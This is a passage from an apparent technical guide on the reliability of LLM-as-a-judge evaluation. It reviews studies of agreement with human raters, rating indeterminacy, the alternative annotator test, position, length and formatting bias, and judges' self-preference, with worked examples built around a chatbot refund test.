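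Newer models can answer more of the questions in *No Free Labels* than the judges in that paper could. But the models being tested are newer too, and testers give them harder tasks. If the judge and the tested model have similar knowledge, the judge will often be unable to answer the questions that the tested model gets wrong.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tested models had to plan a series of calls to software tools, for example to process a contract. The judges graded each plan on four criteria, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order, and a program calculated reference scores for the same criteria. Verma and colleagues measured alignment, which is 100% if the judge's grades equal the program's scores and falls in proportion to the average difference between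 them.

Alignment fell as the users' requests became vaguer, and it fell about 1.5 times faster when the judges had no reference plan. On the hardest requests without a reference, all six judges were within five points of one another for each tested model, so using a larger judge did not solve the problem. Their scores ranged from 69–73% for the weakest model to 83–85% for one of the strongest. Letting one of the judges reason at length before grading changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

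Reference plans lowered average alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a drawback that Krumdick and colleagues did not find. The drop came mostly from the grades for the order of the tool calls. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges stuck too closely to the reference and penalized plans that used a different order but would have worked equally well. A judge in the refund test could make the same mistake by failing a correct reply that doesn't repeat the policy's wording.

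The reference scores in this study come from a program. On 120 of the hardest cases, a human annotator agreed with the program on 92.7% of all grades, but on only 82.5% of the grades for tool inputs. The program penalized harmless extra inputs that the annotator accepted. With reference plans, the judge closest to the program was QwQ-32B, but the judge closest to the annotator was GPT-OSS-120B.

### When people disagree

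Krumdick and colleagues designed their questions to have clear answers, but all three human labels agreed on a definite verdict for only 54% of the responses. They excluded 14% as ambiguous, so their kappas describe the clearer cases. Most datasets have only one human label per item, according to *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), so in most other studies it is unknown how much human raters disagreed.

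More labels don't solve the problem if the raters are undecided. Suppose the chatbot replies, "You should be able to get a refund, as most items can be returned within 30 days." The customer learns that a refund is likely, but the policy covers all items, not most. A careful rater might consider both "pass" and "fail" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy, which arises when the instructions are vague or the rater lacks context.

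Most studies force raters to choose one verdict. Guerdan and colleagues instead propose asking for a response set, which is every verdict the rater considers reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters consider only "pass" reasonable, 30% only "fail", and 30% both. If the raters who consider both reasonable split evenly when forced to choose, 55% of all raters will pass the reply and 45% will fail it.

Suppose that a judge, over many runs, has the same response sets as the human raters but always chooses "fail" when undecided. It will fail the reply 60% of the time. Most people pass the reply and most of the judge's runs fail it, so a forced-choice study records a disagreement even though their response sets are the same. Different views can also produce the same forced choices. If 55% of raters consider only "pass" reasonable and 45% only "fail", the forced-choice result is again 55% to 45%, although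 nobody is undecided.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions tell raters what to choose when they are undecided. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option for replies that could reasonably pass or fail, so that the tester can decide how to treat them. In the example, 60% of raters consider "fail" reasonable, so a cautious tester might fail the reply even though most raters passed it when forced to choose.

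The method used to measure agreement can change which judge looks best. When Guerdan and colleagues compared eight judges on a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice and Mistral Small came seventh. Under response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. Across the 11 tasks and nine models in the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the judge selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by response sets.

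### The alternative annotator test

Some disagreement between people will remain however clear the instructions are. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) take it as their yardstick in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their test asks whether a judge could replace one of the human raters. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same sample of outputs.
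2. The tester sets one person aside, say Anna. For each output, the tester calculates what share of the other people agree with Anna and what share agree with the judge.
3. The judge scores a point if its share is at least as high as Anna's, and Anna scores a point if her share is at least as high as the judge's. If the shares are equal, both score.
4. The tester divides each total by the number of outputs. This gives ρ_judge and ρ_Anna, the shares of outputs on which each did at least as well as the other.
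5. A statistical test checks whether ρ_judge > ρ_Anna − ε. The allowance ε reflects the time and money that a judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, whose labels are expensive, and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
6. The tester repeats steps 2 to 5 for every other person and corrects for the number of tests. If the judge succeeds against at least half of the people, it passes.

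Suppose that, on 100 replies, the judge matches the other raters better than Anna on 8, Anna matches them better on 12, and the two tie on 80. Then ρ_judge is 0.88 and ρ_Anna is 0.92. The judge is slightly worse than Anna, but the gap of 0.04 is smaller than either allowance. The judge succeeds against her only if the sample is large enough to rule out a gap as large as ε.

This procedure has two advantages over comparing average agreement rates. It accounts for the risk that a small sample gives a misleading result, and it compares the judge with each human rater individually, so one careless rater cannot decide the outcome alone.

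### Is human-level agreement enough?

The case for accepting such a judge rests on comparing it with one more human rater. If a tester would be content with that person's labels, and the judge agrees with the other raters as well as the person would, then using the judge instead loses little and spares people a great deal of reading. Requiring closer agreement would hold the judge to a standard that people don't meet. Zheng and colleagues concluded on similar grounds that GPT-4 was a promising alternative to human evaluation.

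In its basic form, the alternative annotator test would approve a judge that misses every failure. Suppose three people agree on all 1,000 replies, 50 of which are failures, and the judge passes everything. The judge matches each person on 950 replies and does worse on 50, so ρ_judge is 0.95 and each person's ρ is 1. The gap of 0.05 is smaller than even the stricter allowance of 0.1, and with 1,000 replies the result is statistically clear. Passing the test is enough if the tester only needs labels that are about as good on average as a person's, but a robustness test depends on the failures, which may be a small part of the sample.

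This judge's unreliability would be detectable from its kappa, but that might not be true of the lenient judge in the first table, which catches only ten of the 50 failures. The lenient judge's kappa of 0.32 is poor, but two people can score just as low when a task's instructions are vague, and the judge would then count as human-level. This comparison is easiest to pass when the human labels are least reliable. A tester who finds low agreement between people should improve the rubric before using that agreement as a standard for the judge.

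Sensitivity and specificity show the problem. The lenient judge has a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 100%, while the careful judge has 80% and about 97%. But a tester needs many failures to estimate sensitivity precisely. If the failure rate is 5%, a random sample of 200 replies would contain about ten failures. If the judge catches eight of the ten, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%, but finding 100 failures by random sampling would require people to label about 2,000 replies.

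The tester can reduce the number of human labels needed by deliberately adding failures to the sample, for instance by changing "30 days" to "90 days" in acceptable replies. The tester should then report the judge's sensitivity separately for the edited replies and for the chatbot's own failures, because a judge may easily catch a wrong number but miss a vague or misleading sentence.

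## Bias from answer order, length and formatting

Agreement figures measure how often a judge errs, but not whether its errors favor certain kinds of answers. An answer's position in the prompt, its length and its formatting can bias a judge, even though they rarely determine whether the answer is acceptable. Length and formatting are a particular problem in robustness testing because a perturbation can change both as a side effect.

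### The swap test

Position bias arises when a judge sees several answers in one prompt. To measure it, a tester shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. The order made no difference if the same answer wins both times, but if the winner is whichever answer is in a particular position, the verdict depended on the order and at least one verdict is wrong. The test needs no human labels, but it can't show that a consistent verdict is correct.

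Suppose the judge has to name a winner. It picks the first slot in both orders for a share f of the pairs, and the second slot in both orders for a share s. Then

flip rate = f + s

P(first slot wins) = ½ + (f − s)/2

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the winner changes when the two answers swap places. The judge's lean towards one slot is how far the share of its verdicts that go to the first slot is from ½. A judge can have a high flip rate and no lean if it picks the first slot in both orders on as many pairs as it picks the second slot in both orders.

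In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran the swap test on pairs of similar answers, which they produced by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question in MT-Bench twice. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 30% of cases and the second in 5%. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of its bias concerned the label "Assistant A" rather than the position.

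A bias toward the first answer like GPT-4's would distort a robustness test. If the tester always put the reply to the clean question first, about 30% of pairs of equally good replies would seem to show a decline caused by the typos, and only 5% would seem to show an improvement. Randomizing the order would bring both shares to about 17.5% on average, but those individual verdicts would still be wrong.

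*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extended the swap test to 15 judges. On MT-Bench, the most consistent judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the same answer in both orders 82% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku did so 57% of the time, and only 23% of the time on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Randomness could not explain these inconsistencies, since most judges gave the same verdict at least 85% of the time when the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged. GPT-4's bias also changed direction between benchmarks, leaning very slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench.

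Shi and colleagues also found that judges were less consistent when the two answers were closer in quality. Part of this relationship comes from how they measured the quality gap. They used the distance of a model's win rate from 50% and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win. A judge that is inconsistent on 40% of pairs therefore can't produce a win rate above 80%, however unequal the answers are. The finding still fits the low consistency that Zheng and colleagues saw on similar answers.

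### Has position bias shrunk?

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with Shi and colleagues' paper, concluded that position bias is now negligible. Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The study compared nine strategies, including a basic prompt, on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, 200 from the LLMBar benchmark, and 375 pairs built to isolate particular biases. For most of those 375 pairs, the right verdict was a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always chose the same side. No judge scored above 0.04 for position bias.

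However, Soumik's position test used pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had already found that their 2023 judges always declared a tie on identical answers, even though the same judges often changed their verdicts when the order of two similar answers was swapped. Those judges would therefore have passed Soumik's test too, so a low score on it is no evidence of progress.

Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash support the same conclusion. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on ordinary MT-Bench pairs and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference was 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have affected these figures.

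Several other studies used the swap test on newer judges:

- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) sampled 1,120 pairs of answers.
- *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot responses that contained advertising.
- Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. They first made the summaries almost equal in length, and the judges had to pick a winner.

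| Study | Pairs | Judge | Verdicts that depended on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Two answers by the same model | GPT-4 | 35% |
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench, answers by different models | Median of 16 | 9% |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench, harder questions with objective answers | Median of 16 | 17% |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Sampled answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% |
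| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Sampled answers | Qwen 3 4B | 44% |
| *LLMAdBench* | Responses with advertising | Mean of eight | 31% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of similar length | Range of four | 24–53% |

The pairs behind the 9% figure were easier to tell apart than those behind GPT-4's 35%, so the gap between the two figures may overstate the improvement. Among the newer studies, the summaries are the closest match to the pairs in a robustness test, and even the most consistent judge on them, GPT-OSS-120B, flipped on about a quarter of pairs. Some leading models seem steadier. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, whereas the median judge flipped more. Position bias has probably shrunk in the best judges, but testers can't assume it is negligible on close pairs.

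The summaries also show why a tester should report the flip rate as well as the lean. When GPT-OSS-120B saw the summaries before the article, it chose the first slot in both orders for 11.3% of pairs and the second slot for 12.3%. Its lean was only half a percentage point, even though the order decided 23.7% of its verdicts.

The direction of the bias depends on the prompt. Zarei and colleagues put the article either before or after the two summaries, and in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article was at the start, and whichever came second for 25.5% when it was at the end. Results for GPT-4o-mini also conflict between studies. Yagubyan found that it favoured the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge*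 (2026), which used news summaries, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 273 pairs and whichever came first for 27. A tester therefore has to run the swap test with the prompt and the kind of output that the real test will use.

### Length bias

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. To isolate the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the repetitive answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 failed on 8.7%.

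Soumik used a similar design with 50 pairs, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash padded one answer with filler. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured the longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). In 25 other pairs, one answer was complete and the other was cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognize missing content.

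Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no length bias. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used a single rubric and warn against applying the result to other rubrics or tasks. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer of two summaries won about 74% of comparisons before the researchers equalized the lengths, and the slightly longer one still won 57% afterwards. Before the adjustment, winners were only 13 to 14 words longer than losers on average. Some of the longer summaries may have been more informative, so bias may not fully explain the 74%.

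Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed a statistical correction. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Simply telling the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise or detailed moved its win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. To estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long, the researchers fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

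P(m wins) = logistic[θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh((len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

Here m is the evaluated model, b is the baseline, and z_m and z_b are their answers to instruction x. The function logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The expression inside the brackets has three parts:

- θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general quality between the two models.
- The part with φ is the effect of length. The regression divides the difference in length by its standard deviation σ, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences.
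- (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x allows for the difficulty of the instruction.

Once they have fitted the regression, the researchers delete the length part and average the remaining probabilities over all instructions.

In a robustness test, m could be the chatbot's replies to misspelled questions and b its replies to clean ones. Suppose the replies are equally good, φ is 1, and the replies to misspelled questions are one standard deviation shorter. Then tanh(−1) is −0.76 and logistic(−0.76) is 0.32, so the shorter replies win only 32% of comparisons. Without the length term, the estimate is logistic(0), or 50%.

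On AlpacaEval, the correction narrowed the range of win rates between concise and detailed answers to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and the ranking by human votes on the website Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Formatting

Style bias is a preference for one presentation over another when the content is the same. Soumik measured it with 50 pairs, each presenting the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each pair appeared in both orders to cancel out position effects. The table shows the results next to the length scores.

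| Judge | Style score (positive = prefers Markdown) | Length score (positive = prefers longer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik checked whether people shared the judges' preference for Markdown. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, Llama 73%, Claude 83%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. Two people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between them and the Gemini models is too large for the small sample alone to explain.

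The preference also varied with the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.00 on factual questions and 0.00 on creative writing, which suggests that customer service questions may be among the worst affected. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* measures style bias by putting a bullet point in front of an answer, and notes that the score also depends on the answer's length.

Human labels can reflect a similar preference. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons from a French website where people vote on chatbot answers. Bold text was the formatting feature most strongly associated with winning, and adjusting for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models. If both the judge and the human raters favour bold text, high agreement between them will not reveal the bias. The voters did not share the judges' position bias, since the first model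 won 49.94% of the comparisons that had a winner.

### Two wrong verdicts on the refund test

Suppose the chatbot answers the clean question about the jacket like this:

> **Yes, you can get a full refund.**
>
> - You bought the jacket 13 days ago.
> - You can return it within 30 days of purchase.

A customer-service model might answer a clean question about returns with a longer, formatted reply, and a misspelled version with only "Yes. You can return it within 30 days of purchase for a full refund." Both replies tell the customer the same thing, but a pairwise judge that favours Markdown or longer answers will probably prefer the longer one. Swapping the order of the replies doesn't correct this bias, because their length and formatting stay the same. If the judge prefers the same reply in both orders, its consistency makes the wrong verdict look reliable.

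If typos in the prompt cause a model to drop formatting from its reply in 400 of 1,000 tests, and the judge prefers the formatted reply in 70% of those, the tester will report that typos made 280 replies worse (28% of all tests), even though none became unacceptable.

The opposite error occurs if the chatbot answers the misspelled question with "I'm sorry to hear that the jacket doesn't fit! Yes, you can get a full refund. You have 90 days from the date of purchase, so there's no need to rush. Just pack the jacket, enclose the receipt and send it back to us." This reply is longer and friendlier, but it triples the shop's actual deadline. A judge biased towards longer answers may rate it higher, and the tester would then record an improvement instead of a failure.

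Single-output grading removes position bias between the two replies, but not bias from length or formatting. Suppose a judge would give a short, correct reply 8 points out of 10. For the reply with the wrong deadline, it deducts two points for the error and adds one for the friendly detail, which leaves 7. If the cut-off is 7, that reply passes. The pass-or-fail rubric for the refund test would prevent this trade-off if the judge notices the wrong deadline. Changes of style can also mislead judges that check outputs for safety.

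### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the two verdicts agree. This doubles the number of calls and leaves some pairs undecided. Soumik tested this remedy, a five-criterion rubric, an instruction to reason step by step before the verdict, and all three combined. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels on the 400 MT-Bench comparisons, with the share of ties in brackets. The human labels were ties in 24% of cases.

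| Judge | Basic prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Both orders | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% (3%) | 66.0% (5%) | 66.2% (3%) | 66.7% (14%) | 65.5% (16%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% (4%) | 65.5% (6%) | 65.5% (5%) | 68.2% (13%) | 71.0% (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% (24%) | 60.0% (24%) | 65.2% (4%) | 58.8% (33%) | 69.5% (12%) |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% (4%) | 64.0% (6%) | 65.4% (11%) | 66.5% (21%) | 65.7% (21%) |
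| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% (4%) | 67.2% (8%) | 66.0% (4%) | 68.0% (17%) | 69.5% (20%) |

The best result was 71.0% (kappa 0.549), for Gemini 2.5 Flash with all three measures. It cost about $0.001 per comparison, against $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4 with the same measures. Gemini's lead over Claude and Llama is only six of the 400 comparisons, so it is safer to say that the cheaper judge did about as well than to conclude, as Soumik does, that a cheaper judge with the right prompt can outperform a leading one. The four strategies missing from the table were a majority vote over three runs, a panel of different models, a reference answer, and a larger combination of methods.

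Checking both orders lowered agreement on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, by 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 11.1 for GPT-4o. Agreement fell because the rule either keeps a verdict or replaces it with a tie, and a tie is never correct on a benchmark where every pair has a winner. Counting undecided pairs as "no change" in a robustness test causes similar errors, because some of them will be real declines, so the tester should report them separately. If 60 of 1,000 pairs show a consistent decline and 250 are undecided, the share of replies that got worse could be anywhere from 6% to 31%, even if every consistent verdict is right.

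Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't eliminate order bias on its own. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to a simple pairwise prompt, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight combinations of judge and layout, often because the judge declared a tie in only one order. The option worked better when the judges also analysed each summary before comparing the two on four separate criteria. Together, the tie option and prior analysis reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criteria alone. The judges then named a consistent winner for only 9% to 29% of pairs and declared a tie in both orders for 51% to 67%. Verdicts on the remaining 11% to 36% still depended on the order.

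A robustness test could plausibly produce many ties, but Zarei and colleagues had no human labels to show whether the ties were correct. Median disagreement remained highest on informativeness, at 43%, compared with 4% on fluency. A judge with this weakness could easily miss that a reply leaves out a refund deadline, for example.

Dubois and colleagues' regression requires no extra calls to the judge, but it corrects an average win rate rather than the verdict on a particular reply. It can also hide a real drop in quality. If typos make a chatbot leave out the deadline, its replies become both shorter and worse, and the regression may attribute the lower win rate to length. In one test, the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.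 Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced this only to 12.2%.

Zarei and colleagues had the models rewrite their summaries until the lengths matched, which took up to 100 attempts per article. This method is unsuitable for a robustness test because rewriting could fix or introduce the errors the tester is looking for.

Rubrics and reasoning don't reliably remove length and style bias. In Soumik's study, reasoning before the verdict reduced the style score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. With all three measures, however, Claude's score was 0.73, higher than with the basic prompt. The three measures also shifted four of the five judges towards longer answers; GPT-4o's length score, for example, rose from −0.04 to +0.28. The prompt that produced the best overall agreement with people was therefore not the least biased.

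To reduce formatting bias, the tester can use a program to strip bold text and bullet points from both replies before the judge sees them. The tester shouldn't do this if the formatting is part of the task, for example when a user has asked for a table. To measure length bias, the tester can take replies that people have already accepted, add or remove filler without changing the facts, and count how often the judge's verdict changes. Someone has to check that the edits left the facts alone, but this method measures the bias on the chatbot's own replies.

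## Self-preference and errors shared between models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than human labels warrant. Swapping the order of two answers or stripping their formatting does not remove this bias, because it depends on which model wrote them. A judge that often prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since a strong model often writes the better answer. A judge that picks its own answers in 80% of comparisons shows signs of self-preference if people pick them in only 65%, but not if people also pick them in 80%.

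Self-preference and shared errors become a problem in robustness testing when the judge and the chatbot are the same model or closely related ones. A business that already pays for one company's models could easily end up using them for both roles.

### Recognition or familiarity?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing win rates based on model judges' verdicts with win rates based on human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that they had too little data to determine whether the models showed self-preference.

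Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges prefer their own outputs because they recognize them. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

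The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to recognize their own work. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose with it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. In another experiment, the prompt named the author of each summary, sometimes wrongly. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled with their own name, but on the other, swapping the names had no clear effect.

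Panickssery and colleagues say that these experiments support their explanation but don't prove it. They also had no human ratings of the summaries, so their evidence that the preference was partly unjustified is indirect. When two models judged the same pairs, the scores that each gave its own summaries added up to more than 1. The total would have been exactly 1 if both models had shared the same unbiased view, but it doesn't show which of them was biased.

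Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did compare judges with people, using votes from Chatbot Arena. They defined self-preference as

P(judge picks its own answer | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people picked that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other model's. The difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. It may overstate GPT-4's bias toward its own answers, because GPT-4 rarely lost and its losses may have been close cases, in which any judge makes more mistakes.

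Wataoka and colleagues explain the effect by familiarity, which they measure with perplexity. Perplexity shows how predictable a model finds a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)]

A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, meaning that the model can predict it well. The researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. Most judges favoured the more predictable answer, and four of the six did so clearly more than people did. For four judges, the results at a given difference in perplexity were nearly the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer.

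This test left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because its perplexity values were not available. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could recognize its own text by how predictable it is. For a tester, the remedy depends on the cause. Paraphrasing might help if the bias comes from recognition, because it disguises the author. If familiarity causes the bias, a judge will also favour an unrelated model that writes in a similar style.

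### Justified and unjustified self-preference

When a task has a checkable answer, it is possible to tell whether a judge was right to choose its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. It then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

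On the maths questions, about 97% of Qwen 2.5 72B's verdicts for its own answer were justified. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is the right one in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and the other answer is right in the remaining 50. If it chooses its own answer in all 950 and in 43 of the 50, almost 96% of those choices are justified, but it misses 86% of its errors.

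Chen and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to defend their own wrong answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which subtracted reference judgments from the judge's scores to account for answer quality, found less self-preference in larger models. These findings may be compatible, because a larger model makes fewer errors and so can defend a larger share of them while still showing less bias overall.

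A robustness test is about the errors, so the 86% deserves attention. But does the judge choose the wrong answer because it wrote it, or because it cannot see the mistake? Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the control that this question requires. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. If s is the probability that the judge chooses an answer over the reference, then

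self-preference = s(own worse answer) − s(another model's worse answer)

The researchers repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control. The table shows some of their results.

| Judge | Task | Chooses its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Factual knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
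| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average across the experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some samples were small (the first row covers 20 questions), and language models decided which answer was worse for summaries and other subjective tasks. Even so, most of the self-preference measured in earlier studies was probably poor judgement on hard questions.

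That should give a tester little comfort, because Qwen still chose other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 34% on the maths questions in the first row. A judge from another company removes the 20-point excess, but it reduces the remaining 34% only if it detects mistakes that Qwen misses.

### Twenty models compared

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders.

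The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. For the baseline, the researchers took pairs of other models' answers, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and measured the share of pairs in which the judge chose the target both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, so its score was 0.307.

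| Judge | Own answer chosen in both orders | Baseline | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | 0.152 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. A tester therefore can't guess which way a judge is biased. The model's ability doesn't help predict this, because the study found no clear relationship between a model's bias score and the quality of its answers. A Tech Times news article, *When AI Grades AI* (2026), reported that stronger capability "often came bundled with a heavier thumb on the scale", but the study's comparison of quality and bias doesn't support this.

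Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences for length and style from the scores, but it can't fully do so. Either of two other models' answers can be the target, so a preference for long answers helps the target in some pairs and hurts it in others. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still get a positive score. The definition of equal quality also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini. Three people grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, with close cases deliberately overrepresented, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

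### Self-preference in pass-or-fail grading

The refund test grades each reply separately, so the judge never sees its own reply next to a rival's. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, examined this kind of grading. Twelve models wrote outputs and also judged them, deciding for each requirement whether the output met it. In IFEval, the requirements were instructions such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, they were tests that a piece of code had to pass. A program could establish the right verdict in both cases. The researchers calculated

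ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge misses its own failures twice as often. The table also includes HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. It has no program to check the answers, so a majority vote of five models served as the reference.

| Judge | Instructions (IFEval) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Medical chat (HealthBench) |
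|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
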